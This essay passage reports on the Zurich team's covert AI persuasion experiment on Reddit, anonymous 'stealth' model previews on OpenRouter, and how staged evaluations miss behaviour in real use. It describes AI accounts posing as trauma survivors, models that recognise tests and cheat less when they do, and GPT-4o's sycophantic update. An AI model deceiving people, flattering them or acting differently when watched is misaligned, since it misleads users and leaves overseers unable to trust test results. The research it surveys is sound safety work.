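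The forum's moderators objected to the lack of consent, the personal profiling and the false identities. They also argued that the experiment was unnecessary, because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without involving its members. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the experiment's remaining accounts.

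MacGregor thought that the researchers meant well and praised their openness once they had come forward, though he said most of the other moderators were less forgiving. He was hurt by the loss of a place he had joined because, as he told Ho, it seemed "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". He also argued that the researchers had considered only whether a comment might traumatise an individual, not what the experiment would do to the community.

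The researchers apologised for the disruption but defended the design. They argued that earlier persuasion studies took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants, and that people who have consented can't show how they would respond to persuasion they don't know about. Malicious groups wouldn't announce themselves, they said, so "an unaware setting was necessary". In their first message to the moderators, they had described the forum as "an ethical scenario", because its members ask for arguments against their own views.

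People who post on r/changemyview want others to argue against them, which makes the experiment less intrusive than secretly trying to persuade people who had not invited debate. But members agreed to this under rules that excluded undisclosed bots, and they had reason to think that a commenter who claimed to be a rape survivor was one.

### Would disclosure have spoiled it?

Labelling each comment as AI-written would have changed the experiment, but general notice would have disrupted it much less, as in the online games. The moderators could have announced that a small number of accounts would be AIs taking part in a study over the next few months, and let posters opt out. The researchers reported that their accounts wrote 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that received about 7,000, or roughly one in 500. A poster's chance of encountering an AI was higher, because the accounts replied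 mainly to new posts. Even so, the forum was more like AlphaStar's ladder, where notice did little harm to DeepMind's test, than Cicero's small league.

Researchers can also obtain consent without revealing whether participants are talking to a person or an AI, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants agreed beforehand to possible exposure to persuasive information. As Trott explains in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, people can consent to a study's risks even if the researchers mislead them about its purpose. The Zurich team is right that people who enrol in a study differ from people using a forum. That is an argument for running a field experiment with notice, but it doesn't show that the experiment had to be secret from everybody.

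The experiment certainly didn't have to be secret from the moderators, who weren't its subjects. Telling them would not have spoiled the results, but they have said they would have refused to allow it. The secrecy therefore served two purposes, keeping members' behavior natural and preventing the moderators from refusing, and the researchers' scientific argument covers only the first.

Other researchers have tried designs between full secrecy and full disclosure. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), the team labeled its Reddit accounts as research bots in their profiles, but not in each comment. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have missed this and recommend clearer labels. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), the team gave Reddit users awards from accounts presented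 as humans or bots. That team didn't seek informed consent either, and planned to debrief users through a public post. The design still involves deception, but an unexpected award is a much smaller intrusion than an argument built on an invented trauma. *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025) offers researchers a separate discussion platform where people consent before they take part, but this means giving up the natural setting.

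The defence also depends on the value of the knowledge. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research. Laboratory studies couldn't fully answer the important question of how persuasive covert AI accounts are in a real forum. But the philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that the main finding agreed with what laboratory experiments had already shown. The experiment mostly added an estimate of the AI accounts' advantage outside a laboratory, and the missing posts and the human baseline make that estimate uncertain.

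A better design would also have been less harmful. The researchers could have compared replies that invented a personal history with replies that didn't. This would have shown how much of the persuasion came from good arguments and how much from false testimony, which a platform would want to know to defend itself. If the invented histories had added little, the researchers could have dropped them early. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics", and in this experiment both faults came from the design.

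### Who was harmed

The university judged the risk of trauma to be minimal, and no published evidence shows that a comment traumatised anyone, but trauma is a narrow measure of harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote that the forum members' reaction was evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, called the experiment the worst ethics violation she had seen in internet research. Several scholars thought it was worse than Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' moods.

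The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) identifies two harmed groups that a review focused on the forum's posters would miss. The first is the marginalised people whom the accounts impersonated. When an account posing as a Black man dismisses Black Lives Matter, readers take the view more seriously because they think he speaks from experience, and real Black members then have to argue against an invented person. The second is researchers who do ask permission, because a scandal gives platforms a reason to deny them access. The Coalition also thought companies were probably running many more such experiments with even less oversight.

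Jaidka and Ahmed concluded in 2026 that rules built around individual consent don't fully cover studies like this one. They suggested that future guidelines include community consultation, disclosure of AI authorship and a ban on impersonating identities in debate forums. Consultation would have had the greatest effect here. It would also give moderators a veto over research that some members might welcome, but moderators do the work that makes the forum worth studying and are much better placed than a distant faculty committee to know what members will accept.

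### The aftermath and the unpublished results

The moderators had asked for an apology and a promise not to publish, but at first they got neither. The university's commission replied that it had no power to prevent publication and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to the importance of the findings. Within days of the public disclosure, the researchers decided not to publish, "on their own accord" according to the university. They then issued a "full and deeply felt apology", as quoted by Swissinfo. By then, one of them had written to Giovanni Spitale, a Zurich scholar who opposes such experiments, that they were "receiving dozens of death threats". The researchers' names have not been published.

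The faculty's ethics committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. However, the committee can only advise, so researchers could still ignore it. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users. When Swissinfo spoke to her, she had not opened a formal investigation, partly because it was unclear whether the university or the individual researchers were responsible. Reddit announced "formal legal demands" against both the university and the researchers. No outcome of those demands, or of the university's internal inquiry, appears to be public.

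A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had also improved its automated detection, and Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that Reddit was doing more to verify that users are human. The researchers had called for defences like these.

The moderators wanted the results withheld because of the incentives that publication would create. MacGregor argued that if a prominent journal rewarded the experiment, the forum would become "just another sandbox for researchers". This fear is reasonable, because academic careers depend on publications and a formal warning is a minor penalty compared with the benefit of a famous paper. The Atlantic's writer still thought it a shame that nobody would ever fully assess whether the findings were accurate.

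The Zurich researchers withheld the paper after its main claim had become public. The abstract had circulated, Retraction Watch kept a copy, and newspapers had reported the sixfold advantage. But others can't check that claim without the unpublished data. Jaidka and Ahmed could study the wording of the comments because the moderators had released them, but they couldn't tell which model wrote a comment or whether it was generic, personalised or community-style. The Zurich researchers could still give an independent body each post's assignment, the list of discarded posts and the delta counts, without the personal profiles and without getting career credit for a publication. That body could then establish whether the advantage holds up despite the deletions.

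## Stealth models on OpenRouter

Users of a stealth model on OpenRouter know they are using an AI, unlike the people who argued with the Zurich accounts, and they pick the model from a page that describes it as anonymous. But they can't find out which company receives their text. This matters more than it does on Chatbot Arena, where visitors mostly type questions, because coding tools send whole files, which often contain other people's work and personal details.

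### How a request reaches an unnamed company

OpenRouter passes requests to the stealth models it lists but does not develop or run them. When a programmer asks a coding tool to fix a bug, the tool sends OpenRouter the name of the chosen model, the conversation so far, the contents of any files it has opened, and a key that identifies the programmer's account. OpenRouter picks a provider, a company whose servers run that model, then forwards the text and relays the answer. A well-known model may have several providers, so OpenRouter can switch to another if one fails. Ox Alpha had only one provider, so OpenRouter forwarded every request to it.

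OpenRouter uses the same request format as OpenAI, so a programmer whose tool is already connected can switch models by changing one name. This helps explain how an unknown model can attract very heavy use in a few days. In an early snapshot of Ox Alpha's listing, one of the largest sources of traffic was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had sent the model 1.52 billion tokens. Programmers were using an Anthropic product while their code went to one of Anthropic's competitors.

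According to OpenRouter's help pages, one account-wide setting restricts requests to providers that store nothing, and another excludes providers that may train on users' requests. If an employer had turned on the storage setting, it should have blocked requests to Ox Alpha, because the model's provider kept every prompt. But the setting applies only to requests sent through OpenRouter, and programmers could also reach Ox Alpha another way.

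### Quasar Alpha and its disguise

The practice began on 3 April 2025 with a free model called Quasar Alpha. OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) announced it as the first unreleased model that all the platform's users could try. The company warned that it would log all prompts and answers so that it and the unnamed laboratory could see how people used the model and where the model fell short. OpenRouter also asked users for comments in a chat channel.

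The laboratory was OpenAI. According to Roo Code, OpenRouter's staff had about 24 hours to remove the traces that would reveal this. They disguised the error messages, because each company's service reports errors differently. They also changed the identifiers attached to each answer, because OpenAI's begin with "chatcmpl-". They did not hide how the model split text into tokens or how it formatted tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to open a file or run a command.

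Users soon found clues to who had made the model. *Quasar Alpha*, a post by Kilo, another maker of coding tools, pointed out that the model's tool-call identifiers matched OpenAI's format. The model also accepted a "name" field in messages, which only OpenAI and xAI supported at the time. By then Quasar Alpha had been the most used model for programming on OpenRouter for several days.

On 14 April, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed that both codenamed models were tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenRouter shut off both free versions at once. It chose not to redirect their traffic to the paid model because users would have received unexpected bills.

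### Withheld names and false ones

Three months later OpenRouter took a different approach and listed a model, Cypher Alpha, that was "presented as a release from Cypher Labs, a fictional provider" (OpenRouter, *New Stealth Model*, 2025). The real creator logged the prompts and could train on them.

When a tester withholds a name, users know that something is missing and can take that into account when deciding what to send. A false name removes this warning. Somebody who believed Cypher Labs was real might add it to their firm's list of suppliers, search for complaints, find none and feel reassured. OpenRouter told readers of the announcement that the company did not exist, so it did not deceive them. But anyone who heard from a colleague only that the new model came from Cypher Labs would have been misled. The invented company also added nothing to the test, because a codename alone hides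 the brand just as well.

The models that followed in 2026 mostly went back to withholding their developers' names. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* recounts that Pony Alpha appeared on 6 February, free and unattributed. Five days later, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, confirmed that it was part of its GLM-5 system. Hunter Alpha, the Xiaomi model that many people took for DeepSeek's, followed on 11 March. When Reuters asked the chatbot who had made it, it answered, "I only know my name, my parameter scale and my context window length," according to a report carried by TechCentral. It did describe itself as a Chinese model. A chatbot's account of its own origins is poor evidence, but declining to answer is still better than naming the wrong company.

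OpenRouter announced Elephant Alpha on 13 April. BestHub's *Elephant Alpha* (2026) describes it as a fast, free model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and reports speculation about its origin. Union Alpha turned out to be Pareto, from the company Unbiased, and Space Bunny Alpha was a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. OpenRouter's *Stealth* page lists another model, Crouton Alpha, from 3 November 2026, whose developer also chose to remain anonymous.

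Over the same period, the terms for users' data became somewhat narrower.

| Codename | First listed | What happened to prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | April 2025 | OpenRouter and the laboratory logged them to study use and improve the model |
| Cypher Alpha | July 2025 | The creator logged them and could train on them |
| Hunter Alpha | March 2026 | The provider logged them and could use them to improve the model |
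| Owl Alpha | April 2026 | The provider could log them and use them to improve the model |
| Ox Alpha | August 2026 | The provider kept them but did not train on them |
| Crouton Alpha | November 2026 | The provider could keep them but not train on them |

A promise not to train on users' text is useful because a model can sometimes repeat text it has learned, but the promise doesn't reduce the number of companies that hold a copy of that text.

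### Ox Alpha's six days

Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026 on OpenRouter and in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with its own connection to the model. Riley (2026) reported in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* that OpenCode advertised almost unlimited use and capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. The model accepted text, images and video, and could take in about a million tokens at once, enough for a sizeable program. OpenRouter told users that free access would end on 24 August, while OpenCode promised a week of it.

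Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026) reports that use of Ox Alpha peaked at more than 5 trillion tokens in a single day. Hunter Alpha had taken several days to reach 160 billion. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, tried Ox Alpha and called it "very impressive", according to The Next Web.

The promises about data depended on where a user looked. OpenRouter wrote on the model's page that the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. Riley found that the site's broader terms for anonymous previews also covered training, evaluation and improvement. OpenCode advertised that its unnamed provider kept nothing. These statements could all have been true, because a provider can delete requests from one service and keep those from another, and it can forgo a use that the broader terms permit. But users could not check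 with the provider, because they did not know who it was.

The early scores were confusing too. Ben Davis, a developer, ran the model on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. 李 writes in the Chinese news report *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* that the model passed eight. On the same tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 65%, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 each scored 62%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 52%.

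Ten tasks are too few to support that ranking. If they were a random sample of the benchmark, eight passes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%, a range that includes all the rivals' scores. The comparison was also uneven, because 李 notes that the number of runs differed between models. A score of 52% is impossible with one attempt at each of ten tasks, so Davis must have averaged several attempts for some of the other models. Davis himself warned about the small sample. When he then ran the full benchmark, Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6-sol at its middle setting.

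By then the Chinese report had already run with a headline about a mystery model beating GPT-5.6 and Claude. Anonymity probably made this worse. When a company launches a model under its own name, it usually publishes a full set of results. These may be flattering, but others can check them against their own. Here, one developer's results on ten tasks were among the few available.

On 26 August, Z.ai identified Ox Alpha as its model. Its announcement on X, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, described the model as "Previously previewed as Ox Alpha, running entirely on Chinese AI chips". The company also released the weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. A firm with enough computing power could then run the model on its own machines without sending its code to anyone, whereas during the preview it had to hand over the code to try the model.

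### How fingerprinting works

Many people had suspected Z.ai for days because they had fingerprinted the model, meaning they had measured its traits and looked for a known model that shared them.

The most useful trait for identifying a stealth model is usually its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Companies build their own vocabularies of word fragments, so the same paragraph may come to 212 tokens in one model and 230 in another. Services normally report the count with each answer because they charge by the token. A tester can send the same texts to the unknown model and several known ones, then compare the counts. Program code, rare words and mixed languages work best because vocabularies differ most there.

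Davis did this with 25 prompts, according to 李. Ox Alpha's token count was always exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's, which suggests that the service adds the same hidden text, perhaps a short instruction, to every request. Without those 75 tokens, the counts were identical. A model with a different vocabulary might match on one or two short prompts by chance, but hardly on 25.

He also gave Ox Alpha four video clips, and it used exactly as many tokens as GLM-5V-Turbo, a Z.ai model that reads images and video, at about 147 tokens per second of footage. Ox Alpha rejected audio, which made Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5, another candidate, less likely because that model accepts audio. Ox Alpha used about 1.3 emojis per thousand characters, close to the rate of GLM and Alibaba's Qwen models, whereas Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none. Emoji use is weak evidence, because a developer can change a model's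 style with one line of instructions. Davis was 99% confident that the model was Z.ai's.

Another developer, known as unclecode, automated the comparison in a tool called modelprint. It sends nine probes to a service and compares the responses with those of known models. Riley reported that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four tokenizer measures, and that no other laboratory's best candidate matched more than two of those four.

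Some people still disagreed. One analysis of the tokenizer pointed to an encoding OpenAI had developed, and The Next Web mentioned a theory that the model belonged to Microsoft. By the weekend, the analyst Andrew Curran thought people were "less sure of anything" than the night before.

The modelprint documentation says that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity." A company tends to use the same tokenizer and serving software for many of its models, so all of them will match. Other companies' models may also match if they build on a tokenizer or weights that the company has published. Davis's 25 matching counts were far more likely if Ox Alpha used Z.ai's tokenizer than if it used OpenAI's. But they were about equally likely whether the model was GLM-5.3, an unreleased relative of it, or another company's product built on the same parts, so they did little to show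 which of these it was.

The tests pointed to the right company but did not identify the model. The closest match was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released six days before Ox Alpha appeared, and 李's report took the evidence to suggest an unreleased flagship. Ox Alpha was actually a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) notes that it had a different architecture from Z.ai's earlier models and, according to the company, cost a tenth as much to run as its predecessor.

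Hunter Alpha shows that the choice of trait matters when identifying a model. The engineer Daniel Dewhurst told Reuters that the model's style of reasoning was probably the strongest sign that it came from DeepSeek. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, looked at how it handled tokens and at signs of its architecture, and correctly concluded that it was probably not DeepSeek's next model.

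A stricter method looks at the numbers behind the words. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In the usual design, it calculates these scores by multiplying its internal state by a fixed table of numbers:

$$\text{scores} = W h$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that changes with the text, and $W$ is the fixed table. The vocabulary may have over 100,000 tokens, but the scores can vary only in as many independent ways as there are numbers in $h$. They therefore always fall within a small part of the space of possible scores, and $W$ determines which part. *Unveiling Hidden Model Fingerprints in API-protected LLMs* (2026) uses this property to identify models from their outputs, with the aim of protecting developers whose models others have copied.

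This kind of fingerprint comes much closer to identifying a particular model, because it depends on the trained weights rather than on the software around them. But the tester needs detailed information about the scores, which many services don't provide, and a known model to compare them with. Z.ai did not release GLM-5.3-Flash until the preview ended, so during the preview the method could at most have ruled out models that were already public.

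### What users could not check

Most hobbyists guessed who had made a stealth model for fun, but for some firms the answer had legal consequences. The US Commerce Department added Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, to its Entity List in January 2025. According to Riley, the department stated in the rule that the companies it added were advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

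The Entity List restricts exports to a listed company. It does not forbid people to use that company's products, and OpenRouter now offers GLM-5.3-Flash openly under Z.ai's name. Using Ox Alpha was therefore not unlawful in itself. But a prompt also sends information to the provider, and sending certain technical material to a listed company can require a licence. This might apply to an engineering firm's unpublished design software, but is unlikely to apply to a file from a public project or a question about sorting a list.

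When a provider is named, the firm's export officer looks it up and then considers what staff plan to send. Ox Alpha's provider was anonymous, so the officer could not look it up or learn which legal entity received the prompts or which country the servers were in. Davis's 99% figure would have been little help, because fingerprints don't show the legal entity or the server location. The sensible choice was to prohibit the model or allow it only for harmless code, but a programmer who connected it to a coding tool on the first afternoon may have done so without asking anyone.

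OpenRouter knew, or could have found out, who the provider was and could have checked the name against the list itself. Its current stealth agreement doesn't promise users such a check, and it says OpenRouter may withhold a provider's "name or origin" if the provider asks. A user who asks may therefore be told neither the company nor its country.

Users also had trouble telling the real service from imitations. Netcraft, a security company, counted 80 new domains containing the model's name between its launch and Z.ai's announcement. Ox Alpha had no official chat page, so other people made their own. On 26 August, before the announcement, one of these pages was Google's top result for the model. Another site suggested that visitors paste in "an entire codebase". Such pages passed questions on to the free model, so their owners could read everything visitors typed.

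Netcraft did not show that any of the owners of the 80 domains misused what they received, but it identified a problem specific to anonymity. A company normally asks web hosts to take down sites that impersonate it. Z.ai could not do that without revealing that the model was its own, and users had no official site to compare with the imitations.

### Reading the stealth agreement

ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' terms, noted on 7 July 2026 that OpenRouter now required users of stealth models to accept a separate agreement. The version of the agreement discussed here dates from 14 September, nearly three weeks after Z.ai's announcement, so an earlier version applied to Ox Alpha's users.

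Section 3 of OpenRouter's terms grants free access "in consideration for the provision of your User Content", so legally the user is exchanging data for access. GPT-4.1 gives an idea of what that access is worth. At its launch prices of $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, a coding session that read a million tokens and wrote 50,000 would have cost $2.40. That is a fair exchange for a toy project but looks rather poor for a company's main product, and the employee using the model may not have the authority to agree to it.

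Users give OpenRouter a perpetual, irrevocable licence to their content. When a model's listing discloses training, OpenRouter can pass this right on to the provider, but only for training, evaluating and improving the stealth model that the user chose. The terms are less clear for a model like Ox Alpha, whose provider keeps prompts but does not train on them. The agreement permits evaluation and improvement only where the listing discloses training, and it does not specify what else a provider may keep prompts for or when it must delete them.

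In section 1, the user warrants that everyone concerned has consented, and can be liable if that is untrue. A user can hardly keep this promise when other people's personal details are involved. To ask a customer for consent properly, the user would have to explain who will receive the customer's information, which OpenRouter has agreed with the provider not to reveal. In practice, the warranty shifts the blame to the user if someone complains, without producing any consent.

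The acceptable use policy attached to the agreement prohibits users from submitting health information, financial information, information about children under 13, or anything else that the law treats as sensitive. They also may not use a stealth model on behalf of a third party, except where the agreement allows it. This could prohibit a freelance programmer from using one on a client's code. The ban on sensitive data is sensible, and a person typing into a chat window can follow it. It is much harder to follow with a coding agent, because the agent chooses which files to open.

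The user's identity is replaced with a hashed identifier, a string of characters that is hard to turn back into an account name. If a user's string never changes, the provider can link all of that person's requests, and an email signature in one file may then reveal who sent them all. The agreement doesn't specify whether the string changes. Users also depend on OpenRouter to enforce its ban on identifying them, since they don't know which company it applies to.

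Users must not "publicly disseminate confidential technical information regarding the performance" of a stealth model. The agreement doesn't define "confidential", so a cautious user could read the clause as a ban on publishing test results. Scores that a developer measures independently are arguably not confidential, and a preview meant to gather feedback would make little sense if nobody could discuss it. Davis's correction of his own early score shows why the public needs people to publish their results. The policy also prohibits attempts to get around a model's safety measures, with no exception for researchers, so anyone testing whether an unnamed model would help with a cyberattack would have to break the terms.

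### One customer's email

Suppose a woman emails an online shop about a refund. She gives her name, address and order number, and explains that she missed the deadline because her son was in hospital. An unusual character in her email crashes the shop's support software. A programmer saves the email in the project folder as a test case and asks a coding agent that uses a stealth model to find the fault.

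The agent searches the folder, opens the email and adds its text to the conversation. Each request must include any earlier text the model needs, so the agent typically resends the whole conversation at every step. If it opens the email at the third step of a 40-step job, it sends the email with each of the remaining 37 requests, unless the tool trims older text. Every request goes through OpenRouter to the provider. OpenRouter passes on any personal details in the conversation, whereas Arena filters them out before sharing conversations.

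Only the programmer accepted any terms. The shop's owner may have approved the coding tool without knowing that staff could connect it to an anonymous model. The customer at most accepted the shop's privacy notice, which couldn't have named the company behind the model because the shop couldn't identify it. Her son had no dealings with the shop. The customer and her son are both bystanders, and under the September agreement the programmer has warranted that everyone has consented. The programmer has also broken the ban on health information, possibly without having read past the first line of the email.

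If the customer later asks the shop to delete her email, the shop can clear its database and remove the test file. It can't contact the provider until the provider identifies itself, and it may not realise that the email was sent outside the shop. In the case of Ox Alpha, it would have had to wait up to six days to learn the provider's name. The programmer could have avoided the problem in a few minutes by inventing an email with the same unusual character.

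### The case for stealth previews

There is still a good case for these previews. They are fairly honest compared with the Reddit experiment, because users know that the developer is withholding its name and can choose a named model instead. The Next Web advised European firms to try Ox Alpha "with nothing that matters", but it still called a stealth launch a legitimate way to benchmark a model.

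Developers get opinions from people who are doing real work and who aren't influenced by the brand, which is especially valuable to Chinese companies. Collison's praise for Ox Alpha was more informative because he gave it before Z.ai had identified itself. A preview can also test hardware. Z.ai ran Ox Alpha entirely on Chinese chips, and days with trillions of tokens of unpredictable requests would have shown it how the chips perform under heavy demand. It could have learned that from a free preview under its own name, though perhaps with fewer users.

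Users get free access to a capable model and some influence over the final version. The engineer Nabil Haouam told Reuters that models able to read as much text as Hunter Alpha usually "come with real cost at scale". For a student or a small open-source project, whose code is public anyway, using a stealth model has almost no downside.

OpenRouter also benefits, because a mystery model brings traffic and attention, and a lab whose preview goes well may return, as Z.ai did. OpenRouter presented Quasar Alpha to its users as a chance to help a partner improve the model. Because OpenRouter is the only party in a preview that knows both the user and the provider, it is best placed to protect the people whose data passes between them.

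The hardest conflict concerns the developer's nationality and reputation. A developer hides these facts so that they don't bias people's judgement of the model, but a firm's lawyers may need them to decide whether staff can send it anything. Since the lawyers and the programmers who judge the model's answers are usually different people, the lawyers can learn the developer's name in confidence while the programmers stay blind. In a drug trial, similarly, the doctor doesn't know which patients get the drug, but somebody else keeps the list. This would add paperwork to something that now takes a minute to set up, and names would sometimes leak. But users had linked both Quasar Alpha and Ox Alpha to their makers before the official announcements, so a few more leaks would do developers little harm.

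## What public tests reveal that staged evaluations do not

When a developer previews a model under a codename, members of the public bring requests that testers would not have thought of, and they judge the answers without knowing whose model wrote them. Only the blind judgements depend on the codename, since a named preview would attract much the same requests. This distinction matters because hiding a model's identity has drawbacks for users and bystanders.

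### What public use adds and what anonymity adds

A staged evaluation contains only what somebody thought to include. Public use is more varied, and it changes as people discover what a model can do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. Even careful tests written at that time would have given such conversations too little weight. Members of the public may also return to a model every evening for months, while a tester may spend only an afternoon with it.

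Hiding a model's name keeps brand bias out of people's judgements of it. People also behave unguardedly when they can't tell which player or partner is an AI, as in AlphaStar's matches.

| What a tester may want to learn | Does it take public use? | Does it take concealment? |
|---|---|---|
| How the model handles requests nobody thought to write | Yes, or records of earlier public use | No |
| How people change their requests as they get to know it | Yes, or a long study with volunteers | No |
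| Which serious failures are rare | It takes very many conversations, from any source | No |
| Which answers people prefer when no brand sways them | No | Yes, of the model's name |
| How people respond to an AI they may take for a person | No, volunteers can show most of it | Yes, of which partner is the AI |

Anonymity can even reduce the other benefits. Users need time to find a model's faults and tell each other about them, and codenamed previews tend to be short. Ox Alpha's lasted six days, so it mostly showed how people use a model that is new to them.

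### How many conversations it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000. If the conversations are independent, the chance that $n$ of them include at least one failure is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

where $p$ is the failure rate. An evaluation with 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure. A million conversations should include about ten, and the chance that they include none is roughly 1 in 22,000. A developer who wants a 95% chance of at least one failure needs about 300,000 conversations.

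A clean test result doesn't rule out rare failures. If 10,000 tests turn up none, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The formula gives only the chance that a failure happens. Somebody still has to notice it, as the complaints about Sydney in India showed. Developers can scan every conversation with software, but software has trouble picking out rare failures. Suppose ten conversations in a million contain a failure, and the software catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. Somebody then has to read through about 1,000 harmless conversations to find the nine failures.

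Volume can also be misleading, because a million similar conversations test less than the formula suggests. A preview aimed at programmers can process trillions of tokens a day, as Ox Alpha's did, and may still receive hardly any questions about medicines.

A developer can find a rare failure faster by testing the kinds of conversation where it is likely. Suppose all the failures occur in the 1% of conversations that mention medicines, at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Testing 10,000 of those conversations should produce about ten failures, and the developer can then divide the rate by 100 to estimate how often ordinary users will see one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) suggests skewed sampling of this kind for failures as rare as one in ten million conversations. The method works only if someone correctly guesses where the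 failures are. Public use is most valuable where nobody can guess, but it reveals a failure only by exposing someone to it.

None of this requires a codename, and a codename may make failures harder to notice. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a named model can complain to the company, a regulator or a journalist. If the model has only a codename, they can complain to the platform, which may not pass the complaint on. Outside researchers also can't check whether the developer's other models have the same fault.

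### Models that can tell when they are being tested

Another weakness of staged evaluations is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make the results a poor guide to ordinary use. This problem seems to be getting worse as models improve.

To measure how well models recognise tests, researchers show them transcripts from tests and from real use and ask which are which. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tried this with 1,000 transcripts and nine leading models. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, used newer tests and 12 models, and found scores from 0.76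 to 0.89. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

These figures probably overstate how often a model would notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked it directly. They also depend on which real conversations the benchmark includes. In one part of the study, six models judged real conversations produced by all six, and every one rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most like real use. A benchmark with many of those conversations would make tests look easier to spot.

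Models also remark on tests without being asked. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that the rate of such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. The classifiers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six.

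It is harder to find out what models do with this knowledge. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

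*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. In a programming environment that tempted it to cheat, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the large drop for Fable 5.2 suggests that a developer could badly underestimate how often this model cheats if the test is obviously a test.

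Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite when they studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six of their models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

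So staged results can be wrong in either direction, and a developer can't correct them by assuming that models behave worse outside tests. The developer needs tests that look like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT traffic as evaluations, but almost 100% of the traditional tests. According to Williams and colleagues, the obvious clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

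A codename hides the developer from users, but it doesn't remove these clues, because the model receives only what users type. It may even add to them. Williams and colleagues noticed that when GPT-5.2 mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. An anonymous new model attracts people who want to try out its abilities, so its traffic may look more like a test than that of a named model people use for everyday tasks.

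### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small share of ChatGPT users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the launch tests included no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

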